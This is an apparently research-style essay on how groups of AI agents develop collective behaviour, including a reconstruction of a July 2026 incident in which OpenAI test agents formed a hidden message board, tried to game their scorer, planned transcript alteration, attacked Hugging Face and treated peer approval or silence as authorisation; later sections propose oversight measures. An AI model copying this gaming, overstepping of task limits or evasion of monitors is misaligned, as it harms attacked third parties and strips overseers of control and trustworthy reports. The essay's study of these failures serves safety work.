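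A serious limitation is that the agents could normally exchange only single words. When Flint and colleagues let them add short reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that grew with size, but the researchers haven't yet established whether preferences also reverse under those conditions. Like De Marzo and colleagues, they define misalignment as a difference between the members' preferences and the group's outcome, rather than a conflict with human values.

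#### Agreement among a thousand agents

When every agent sees everyone else's choice, larger groups can find it harder to agree. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2026) studied whether groups could agree on one of two equally good options without a leader, a reward or an instruction to cooperate. According to Electronics For You's *AI agents can build consensus on a scale humans can't*, the study tested ten models, and with some models as many as 1,000 agents could agree. Smaller groups agreed quickly and followed the majority more strongly.

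The conformity formula explains why there can be a maximum group size for stable agreement. If the agents have no bias and one option is slightly ahead, the expected margin among new answers is about β times the current margin. With a lead of 10 percentage points and a β of 1.2, new answers favour the leading option by about 12 points, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.8, they favour it by only about 8 points, and the lead tends to shrink. If conformity weakens as the group grows, β eventually falls below 1, and the group can no longer reach a stable agreement.

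This study measures only the agents' ability to agree. The options were equally good and the agents had no reason to prefer either, so agreeing on one was neither a mistake nor a departure from their views. This ability becomes a problem only when the majority is wrong or the group overrides a preference its members have.

It is unclear how generally conformity weakens as groups grow. In the opinion study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias h tended to shrink. A higher β and a smaller h would each make larger groups more likely to get stuck. The two studies used different options, and the opinion study checked only three pairs, so the models or the questions may explain the different results.

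### What discussion does to moral judgements

Agents that exchange arguments can also shift their views in the same direction, even without a majority to follow. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas in which harming one person would help others. Single instances rated how acceptable the harm was on a scale from 1 to 7. In other trials, two or three copies of a model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a shared judgement and gave ratings as they went. Each copy then reflected privately on the discussion and gave a final rating.

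Groups rated the harm as more acceptable than single instances did in personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch with the same result. In personal dilemmas, the odds that a rating would exceed any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Across models, they ranged from about 1.8 times as high for GPT-4.1, where the difference was significant only in groups of three, to more than five times as high for Gemma 3. Overall, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly from each other.

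Simple conformity doesn't easily explain this result. If copies with similar opinions had only moved towards their average, the average would have stayed the same. Something in the discussion moved the average in one direction.

Groups of people show a similar shift, but apparently for a different reason. One study attributed the shift in people to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the language models were either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker, depending on the model.

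The comparison doesn't completely isolate the influence of other members, because discussion also adds text and reasoning to each instance's context. Having one instance argue both sides for six rounds would show how much of the shift requires a group. If that instance shifted just as far, an overseer could find the problem without running several.

A willingness to sacrifice one person for several is closer to a goal than a preference for a letter is, because it could guide many different decisions. However, the agents only rated imagined actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a group that finds a harm more acceptable would also be more likely to cause it.

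Instructing members to behave well can affect a group in ways that are hard to predict. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and varied how many had instructions intended to make them safer. Groups with more of these agents scored lower on an index of harmful group behaviour when they used English, but higher when they used Japanese. The English result held for three model families, while the Japanese result depended on the model. The index combines several measures, so a higher score doesn't identify a specific harm, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that safer instructions for each member produce a safer group.

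### Agreeing before the search is finished

Conformity can also make a group worse at a task with an objectively best answer. *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents* (Zomer and De Domenico, 2026) compares groups of language-model agents with particle swarm optimisation in searching for the best value of a mathematical function. Particle swarm optimisation is an older method in which simple points move through the possible solutions by a fixed rule and share what they find.

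Single agents made better decisions than the particles. In groups, however, their tendency to agree and to exploit patterns they had noticed could cause **premature convergence**, where the search narrows to one area before the group has found the best solution. Suppose ten people are looking for the lowest point in a foggy mountain range. If one reports a fairly deep valley and the other nine walk there at once, nobody will find the deeper valley across the ridge, even if each person chooses their steps well.

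Changing who communicated with whom reduced the problem, but the groups then usually took longer to converge than the particles did. In the newsletter *Complexity Thoughts*, De Domenico adds that agents working together found the best solution more reliably than isolated ones only if their communication preserved enough diversity. Too much interdependence had a similar effect in the honeybee model.

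People assigned the goal in this task, and premature convergence made the groups worse at achieving it without giving them a different goal. An observer could test whether a group that settled on a poor solution actually preferred it by showing the agents a better one. If they switched, they had only stopped searching too soon.

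## The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, this is the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The incident left unusually full records of how a collective came to pursue a goal nobody had assigned.

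The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote down before acting. It also gave them a copy of the main message board, to which agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

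Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and could read only a small part of the material themselves. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although other instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The instances doing the analysis made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They may also have overstated how well the agents coordinated. The researchers noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out. The counts of messages and agents are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of why an agent did something.

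### From an impossible task to a common aim

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag, that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with large enough budgets to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

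OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Agents rarely gave up, and those that got stuck began looking for ways around the test.

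On July 8, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software packages, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first agent did not realise that it had started this, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

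Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May. OpenAI unknowingly deleted an earlier board when it rebuilt the software store in early July, but new agents had a board again within days. The new agents used the same model as many of the old ones and ran into the same kind of obstacle, so they were likely to try the same thing. This is a simpler explanation than a collective desire to survive, which restoring the board might seem to suggest.

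The agents on the board had different tasks, but those with impossible tasks all needed the scorer to pass them even though they couldn't do the work it was supposed to reward. Within hours, they had worked out which flag each task required, and one agent confirmed the method against a real flag. OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right, so they could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

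They didn't do so, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if the flag already appeared in its transcript. Many agents kept working for days after they had found the right answer.

This false belief is an example of a correlated error. Instances with the same weights drew the same conclusion from the same paper, then saw it repeated in one another's messages. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so none could learn its score and correct the others. The group did better when it could get evidence. For example, when some agents' environments restarted unexpectedly, agents on the board blamed a memory shortage, but dropped that explanation after others reported restarts without a shortage.

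Because of this belief, the agents looked for a general way to make a flag appear legitimate. They divided the work into projects, such as learning how the scorer worked, replacing impossible tasks with solvable ones and altering the records of what they had done. No agent could have done some of this alone. An agent that stops when it submits can't watch the scoring, but it could use the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others afterwards. One agent did this and revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

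The agents never found a general way past the scorer in the period Wijk and colleagues studied. It is also hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The search for information about the scorer led the agents to Hugging Face. The agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset there with records of another AI model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone could get access. Others came to hope that Hugging Face's systems would show how the scorer worked or even contain part of it. The agents thus acquired a new target while pursuing the same aim.

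### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after an agent posted the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes on the work so far. The new agent decided it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and began assigning work to others.

While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. The sample is small, so the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

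The coordinator therefore influenced many agents that it never contacted, but most assignments came from elsewhere. Its priorities also differed from the group's. It was poisoned itself, and more than 15% of its assignments concerned altering transcripts, which made up a smaller share of activity on the board as a whole. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents did most of the coordinating.

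The events of July 12 come close to testing whether the collective needed its leaders. Many agents stopped running at the same moment that night, probably because an outside process ended them. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the AI analysts ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of the coordinators could explain the decline, but so could the loss of many ordinary members or the attack's failure to produce anything useful about the scorer.

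### One success and a rush to join

Early on July 11, an agent got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board. The share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and some of them took part only briefly.

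Such a steep rise looks like recruitment. In support of this, one agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". But a rush can also occur without conformity. If 500 people waiting at a station hear that their train is leaving from another platform, most will walk there even if nobody watches the others. To separate the two causes, researchers could show agents the same news of a success and vary how many others appeared to have joined.

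The agents checked part of what they were told. Before most of them joined, a second agent had confirmed that the method worked, much as a recruited ant inspects a nest for herself. But nobody had confirmed that Hugging Face held anything that would help the agents pass the test, and in this respect they were more like the garden ants that stayed with a poor feeder.

The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how an ordinary instance would behave. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found it. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that found it, so their analysis has no comparison with agents that got stuck and never met the others.

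Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote that it wouldn't take part. Another stayed in the attack but decided not to delete or restart any of the company's machines. In about 1,300 transcripts, the AI analysts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried, so an agent's refusal removed it from the attack without slowing the others. One agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to do it.

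### What the joiners said they wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts examine the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag each reason that appeared in their reasoning:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
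| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or reciprocity | 21 |

Agents had an average of 3.7 tags each, and at least 86 must have had both of the first two. The analysts also picked one main reason each agent had joined. For about 60%, it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

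According to the tags, most agents joined for something that could help them pass. An assignment appeared in only a quarter of cases, so orders can't explain most of the participation. The low figure for helping peers is harder to interpret, because an agent that wanted information about the scorer would receive the first tag whether it wanted the information for itself or for everybody. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little.

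Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent, which became a main coordinator of the attack, hoped to find hidden records of earlier attempts at its own task. It added that even if this failed, it had plenty of budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

### Agents that risked their own task

Several projects relied on experiments that could end the volunteering agent's chance of passing. In one type of experiment, an agent tried to disable its own target program to see whether an easier one would replace it. If none did, the agent had no way to get the original back. One organiser approved such a test only if the volunteer would "accept permadeath".

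The agents had less to lose than this suggests. Suppose an agent believes that it has a 2% chance of passing. An experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes, and the others would gain 200 × 0.01 = 2. If the agent values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

w × 2 > 0.02

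or whenever w is above 0.01. An agent with a 50% chance of passing should volunteer only if w is above 0.25. Poisoned agents thought their chances were close to zero, so even a very weak concern for others could lead them to volunteer.

The coordinator's choice of volunteers fits this calculation. It told some agents to be recruiters, and they looked for agents with little budget left. The recruiters could also apply pressure. One agent had promised to run an experiment, reasoning that it should "obey collective", and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent reminded it that it was poisoned and claimed that the result would save hundreds. The first agent noted its reluctance, weighed the high value to many others against its own low chances, and decided to keep its promise. The records don't clearly show whether it did.

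Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Others urged it to sacrifice itself at once, and it agreed after concluding that its own prospects were already near zero. In contrast, the agent that first proposed collecting information during scoring prepared such an experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting. It estimated that the experiment would probably add little to the information already on the board and could make it fail its task.

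These cases suggest that agents cared about both their own results and the others', and that the balance depended on the stakes and on what the others wrote to them. Agents in Rehm's fishery experiment were similarly sensitive to wording.

The collective sometimes learned from the volunteers' losses. One agent tried to force a restart of its own environment at another's urging and was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, others had warned everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone couldn't have learned from that mistake, because it would no longer have been running.

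### Holds, vetoes and authority

As more agents shared the same files and accounts, they developed conventions to avoid interfering with one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to pause, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to approve one. Agents sent about 3,800 messages of this general kind, compared with about 37,000 that shared information or ideas.

The conventions worked well in some cases. One team had prepared a replacement for a test program, and only one member was supposed to write to the shared copy. When the copy disappeared and that member didn't respond, a teammate hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how the group had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown and restored the copy after nobody objected. The absent member later returned and thanked the teammate.

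Agents could also use a veto to enforce an ethical limit. One agent realised it could email the owner of a private dataset through an account the agents had broken into. It worried that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one complied. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the attack on Hugging Face anyway.

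In another case, however, an agent treated silence as approval. It proposed a riskier action, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and proceeded when nobody answered within about 40 seconds. A single veto could be enough to stop an action, unlike a single stop signal among bees, but only if another agent read the proposal in time and sent an objection that the proposer was willing to obey.

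Approval from a peer could also end an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its task didn't cover running code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent, which had no more right to approve the attack than the first, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

Agents also ignored one another. Some complained that others were violating holds or overwriting their work, and one complained that a peer's automatic updates were blocking a shared queue despite requests to pause them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 had posted signing keys by the end of July 13. At least one agent still appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

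### Why the agents helped one another

A common aim is part of the explanation. According to *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, agents whose goals differ but don't conflict have a reason to work together on whatever would help all of them. The more agents there are and the more their goals differ, the more general that common aim has to be. Suppose one instance in the housing office needs a boiler manual, another needs old letters and a third needs a building plan. All three would benefit from a key to the archive. If ten more instances join with unrelated tasks, the key may be the only thing all thirteen want.

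The essay doesn't discuss the incident, but parts of its argument fit. It predicts that groups will prefer resources they can share without using them up. Two thirds of the tagged agents were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and a password still works for the agent that gives it away. But the agents' aims were not very diverse. Those with impossible tasks all wanted to get past the same scorer, so they had a common aim from the start. That common aim also doesn't explain why some agents gave up their own chance of reaching it.

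Agents might also have helped others in the hope of getting help back, as a reader suggests in the discussion of *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an essay about how the agents described themselves. One agent wrote that helping a peer wouldn't benefit its own task but might free someone to find a general method, which is close to reciprocity. Agents sometimes made explicit trades, but these were a very small part of the activity on the board. Reciprocity explains the exchange of tips better than it explains the sacrifices, because an agent whose experiment ends its run can't receive help afterwards.

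#### Habits from training

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams, where they use an official tool to delegate tasks and exchange messages. It believes that the unauthorised cooperation generalised from this training. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool wrote notes in places that other agents could read. Sometimes this helped them earn a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

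Training on team tasks explains more of the evidence than the other accounts do. An agent trained to accept subtasks from a lead agent may accept them from any agent that writes like one. It might also put the team's result before its own, because subtasks often require that. Developers could test this by training two versions of a model, one with team tasks and one without, and giving both the same impossible test. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report such a comparison, and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

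The problem may not be specific to OpenAI. Anderson notes that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. If Anthropic trains its models in similar ways, which Anderson thinks likely, the same cause could explain this too. It would be more worrying if coordination were a general strategy that models discover whenever cooperation helps them, because removing the team training wouldn't remove it.

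*Liquid Intelligence* offers a related explanation. Developers reward a model for any text that helps complete a task, so it may never learn to distinguish its own plans from those of another instance. An agent that reads a peer's plan may simply carry on with it. The essay rejects general altruism because the agents helped one another but not the people running OpenAI. That objection is fair, but the essay's own explanation also has a problem, because the agents drew at least some distinction between themselves and the rest. They gave themselves names, weighed their own losses against others' gains and argued about who had overwritten whose work.

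#### Calling themselves a swarm

*When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents' description of themselves as a swarm spread through the board and changed their behavior. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm may begin to see itself as a member and write similar messages, adding to those the next agent reads. Agents that see themselves as members might defer to assignments, imitate others and put the group first. The experiments on identity described earlier make this plausible.

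The transcripts contain traces of such a change. One agent wrote that it had started with a hacking challenge but had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But an agent could use the word "swarm" because it had already started working for the group. The essay proposes checking whether the agents' language became more collective over time and whether the agents that used such language most also deferred most. The essay relied on excerpts that OpenAI had shown at a conference, and the later reports contain no such analysis.

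Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which came first. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, proposes a better test, which is to change only an agent's description of its situation and see whether its actions change. Researchers could give two groups of instances identical messages, except that one set refers to "the swarm" and the other to "other users". If both groups volunteered for risky experiments equally often, the word would matter little.

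### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Some critics think the attention to the agents' motives is misplaced. AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who says basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. Khlaaf argues that talk of autonomy or intent attributes to the models something they don't have, makes them look powerful, and excuses the company. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, also blames OpenAI's sloppiness and points out that such a system is built to break into servers. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the incident was not a case of "running amok".

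The record supports much of this criticism. OpenAI put the agents in an environment where they could reach a shared service, gave many of them impossible tasks and did not run its usual monitoring of their reasoning. In late May, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

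Poor security explains how the attack was possible, but not why hundreds of agents worked on it together or what they wanted. Newport also wrote in July, before either full report was available. Agents in ExploitGym were instructed to attack only the target program, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope, so the attack wasn't simply the test working as designed.

One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader of the same post suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks and found communication, concealment and influence over the evaluator useful. Both could be right, because an agent can do a great deal of damage even if it is only pursuing a high test score.

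Rao separates three claims that people in the debate tend to merge. Nobody has shown that the agents invented a new final goal, but they clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, created their own organisation. The critics' case is strongest against the claim about a new final goal. It doesn't explain the assignments, vetoes and sacrifices, which no person had designed for this situation.

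### Which kind of goal was it?

OpenAI assigned each agent the goal of capturing a flag through the intended flaw, and the instructions ruled out other routes. The attack had a different aim. The agents assigned one another work within the collective, but these assignments did more to divide the work than to set the shared goal. Three quarters of the tagged joiners showed no sign of acting on an assignment.

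The aim of getting past the scorer fits the definition of a shared goal much better. Each stuck agent wanted to pass its own test and would have kept trying if the others had disappeared. The agent that started the board was looking for a way to cheat before any others joined it. The attack on Hugging Face was a means to this goal, and some of the willingness to attack existed without a swarm. In May, without any group persuading it, an agent committed a much smaller violation when it used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed during training.

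Some agents also worked to make the collective more capable, with no clear benefit to their own task. This is the best candidate for a group-level goal. Testing one instance with an ordinary prompt wouldn't reveal it, so a better test would give one instance a recording of the board, with no other agents running. If the instance still offered to risk its task, the goal would come from how the model responds to such messages, and an overseer could find it by studying a single instance, as with the bias in the naming game.

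Anderson distinguishes two ways a swarm could behave worse than its members. Contact with the swarm might change each member, or the swarm might be an agent in its own right with worse aims than theirs. The evidence so far favours the first explanation. Agents wrote the collective's aims into their own reasoning, often after reading a message that proposed them. They also blocked one another's work and ignored one another's holds. A single agent controlling all their actions would have had no reason to do this.

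Anderson also predicts that swarms will tend to develop more ambitious goals than their members started with, because agents with ambitious aims need more help, so they are more likely to form groups and their aims are more likely to spread. Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed. The agents sought one another out after getting stuck, but through July 13 they were still focused on passing a test. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that period, so it is unclear whether the aim had changed by then.

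Telling the agents the truth about the scorer would have been the most informative intervention. If they only wanted to pass, those that already had the right flag should have submitted it and stopped. If they had kept collecting credentials and access, wanting to pass could not have explained it. The coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test programs, which is consistent with only wanting to pass, but its transcript ends soon afterwards. OpenAI has since deactivated the main model, so outside researchers would have to run this test with another model, the same impossible tasks and a sealed copy of the message board.

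## What this means for overseeing many instances

An overseer of many instances has to find out how the group behaves before deploying it, decide which of its actions need approval, make sure someone is responsible for the result, and stop the group when something goes wrong. Research on insect colonies suggests a principle for each task. Most of these principles partly apply to AI, but the one about responsibility would mislead an overseer.

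### Testing groups as well as single instances

Biologists can't tell how a colony will choose by testing one ant, and similar caution applies to predicting how a group of AI instances will behave from tests of one. But nobody can test every group under every condition, so Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used records of a group's ordinary behaviour to try to predict how it would respond to an attack.

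Each of their groups had 12 agents acting as security monitors, and the honest ones were all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. All 12 considered the same alert, such as a large transfer of data out of a company, and chose whether to escalate it to a person or dismiss it. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and told each one in its prompt that it would gain 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lose 50 for differing. Each agent remembered its last five pairings. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

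An overseer who had tested only one agent would have wrongly expected two alerts about the same backup to produce similar results in groups. The alerts differed in one minor record, which was missing in the first and had arrived late in the second. An agent deciding alone dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34% of the time. In groups without adversaries, agents dismissed the second alert 28 percentage points more often than the first. No rule required escalation in either case, so neither choice was a violation.

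To forecast an attack, Magistrali and Shani used only the rounds before it. They calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismissed the alert when d of its five remembered partners had dismissed it. Suppose honest agents dismiss with probability m, and k of the N agents are adversaries. The chance that a remembered partner dismissed the alert is then roughly

φ = [(N − k)m + k] / N

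This gives the probability of each value of d from 0 to 5. Averaging g(d) over this distribution gives the rate at which honest agents should dismiss. The forecast is the value of m at which agents who see others dismissing at rate m keep dismissing at rate m themselves.

For example, suppose g(d) = 0.3 + 0.1d. The average of d is 5φ, so m = 0.3 + 0.5φ. Without adversaries, φ equals m, and m settles at 0.6. With three adversaries among 12 agents, φ is 0.75m + 0.25, and m rises to 0.68. With six, m rises to 0.73. An overseer who knew only how one agent decides alone couldn't predict these values, because they depend on how strongly agents respond to one another.

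The researchers recorded their forecasts before running three of the attacks:

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The same curve gave forecasts within five percentage points for groups of up to 48 agents. Guessing 65% for every attack in the table would also have met that standard, but with an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 for the forecasts. Across the wider set of tests, the forecasts were usually slightly too high.

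Showing one agent invented histories and recording its responses takes fewer resources than testing a group. On the alert with the late record, this method overestimated by 18 points how often a group without adversaries would dismiss the alert. It worked much better when a written rule forbade dismissal. A single agent followed the rule almost perfectly, and its responses closely predicted what honest agents did alongside six adversaries that gave no arguments. Group tests therefore seem to matter most where instructions leave room for judgement.

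The response curve can also help predict whether a group will recover after an attack. In the made-up example, a 10-point rise in the dismissal rate makes agents only 5 points more likely to dismiss, so the rise fades once its cause is gone. On the curve that Magistrali and Shani measured, the same rise makes agents at most about 9 points more likely to dismiss. When they replaced six adversaries with honest agents, the average returned close to its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of attack. The groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied could stay stuck because their agents responded more steeply to the majority. An overseer could measure this steepness before deployment, although Magistrali and Shani's estimate was uncertain enough that the true value might be in the range where a group can stay stuck.

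Tests also need to cover different group sizes. In the naming game that Flint and colleagues studied, a preference that was practically certain in groups of 1,000 could easily have looked like chance in a test of ten groups of three. The researchers simulated groups of up to a million agents. They recommend testing a range of sizes, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London. Flint suggests that collusion and deception may also depend on group size, but the naming game can't show this.

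Group size doesn't always matter much. When Magistrali and Shani doubled their group from 12 to 24 without adversaries, the average dismissal rate for their two backup alerts changed by at most one percentage point. A likely reason is that their groups stayed mixed, whereas a naming-game group usually ends in unanimity, which turns a slight tendency into a certain outcome.

Such a test stays valid for less time with AI groups than with ants. Ant workers of one species respond to nests in much the same way from year to year, so findings about one colony help predict the next. A new model version or a reworded prompt can suddenly change an AI group's response curve. Magistrali and Shani couldn't check whether their method works for other models, because the Qwen, Gemma and Phi models they tried hardly varied their answers to these alerts. An overseer should expect to measure the curve again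 for each combination of model, prompt and task.

### Requiring a quorum for high-stakes actions

A colony of ants or bees moves only after enough of them have gathered at one site, so a single mistaken scout can't commit the colony. An overseer could similarly require several approvals before a collective deletes data, spends money or acts on a system outside its own environment. Companies already require multiple approvals from people. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework recommends approval by more than one party for sensitive actions. How well this would work with AI instances as the approvers depends on the details.

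#### Who votes, and on what evidence

Twenty copies of one model can amount to little more than one independent voter, so the number of approvals matters less than how accurate the voters are and what each has examined. Voters should also decide before they see one another's votes. When Magistrali and Shani's monitors remembered their partners' choices and their prompt offered points for agreeing, a minority of adversaries could shift the honest majority.

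The list of voters should be fixed before the collective starts work. An ant has to walk to a nest to be counted there and can't be in two nests at once, but an instance can write "approved" with almost no effort. In July 2026, an agent accepted a go-ahead from a peer that had no authority to give it. An instance should not count towards the quorum if it proposed the action or needs it for its own task.

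Voters also need separate evidence, because repetition can look like confirmation. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) analysed a simulation in which agents scheduled a meeting and adversaries falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. When agents that had accepted the claim reread the full conversation, 58% of their answers were wrong. After Chidichimo deleted an average of about 8 of the 17 messages, only 2% were wrong. A quorum of agents that had all read this conversation would have counted one lie several times. Requiring each approval to cite something the voter checked itself, such as the participant's calendar, would be closer to how an ant inspects a nest for itself.

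#### How long a veto stays open

A veto works only if someone who would object sees the proposal in time. Suppose the people or instances who would object check for proposals at random times, with a total of r checks per hour. The probability that at least one of them sees a proposal within w hours is

P = 1 − e^(−rw)

The table compares five instances that each check every ten minutes on average with one person who checks once an hour:

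| Time allowed for a veto | Five instances (r = 30) | One person (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 28% | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 15% |
| 1 hour | almost 100% | 63% |
| 4 hours | almost 100% | 98% |

In July, one agent waited about forty seconds before it treated silence as approval. A person would almost never have seen the proposal in that time.

Insect quorums suggest a safer rule, which is to require positive approvals before an action goes ahead. An empty nest never reaches a quorum, however long the colony waits, so silence counts as "no". Under this rule a short deadline can only delay an action, whereas it can remove the check altogether if actions go ahead unless someone objects. A veto period is therefore better as an addition to a quorum than as a replacement for one.

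Ants stop checking how many others are present once they have sensed a quorum. If AI instances did the same, an approval could remain in force after the facts behind it had changed. An approval should therefore cover one specific action for a limited time, and lapse if the plan or the evidence changes.

#### Votes for people

People make different mistakes from a panel of copies, so a human vote can add more than another instance's vote would. Suppose a panel approves 20% of harmful proposals and a person reviewing them alone would also approve 20%. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get through. But if the person follows the panel half the time and judges independently the other half, the share rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%. The person should therefore see the evidence before the panel's verdict.

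A collective of AI instances can act faster than people can review its actions. Anthropic points out that agents may soon deal with one another more often than with people, and that existing institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough. If a collective proposes thousands of actions a day, a person who has to approve them all will stop reading them. A human vote is practical only for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, and people have to write that list in advance. For everything else, the collective depends on automatic checks and on people being able to stop it easily.

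### Keeping someone responsible

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a group of careful AI instances often doesn't look after safety when no one is in charge. Insect colonies give some reason to expect otherwise. Ant colonies do without a responsible individual, and a worker bee that finds another worker's egg removes it without a supervisor assigning the job.

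Researchers gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers who couldn't message one another. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 people to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which one to give up.

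With some models, teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about five points with Opus 4.1 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's result on one task didn't predict its result on the other, and more capable models were not reliably safer in teams.

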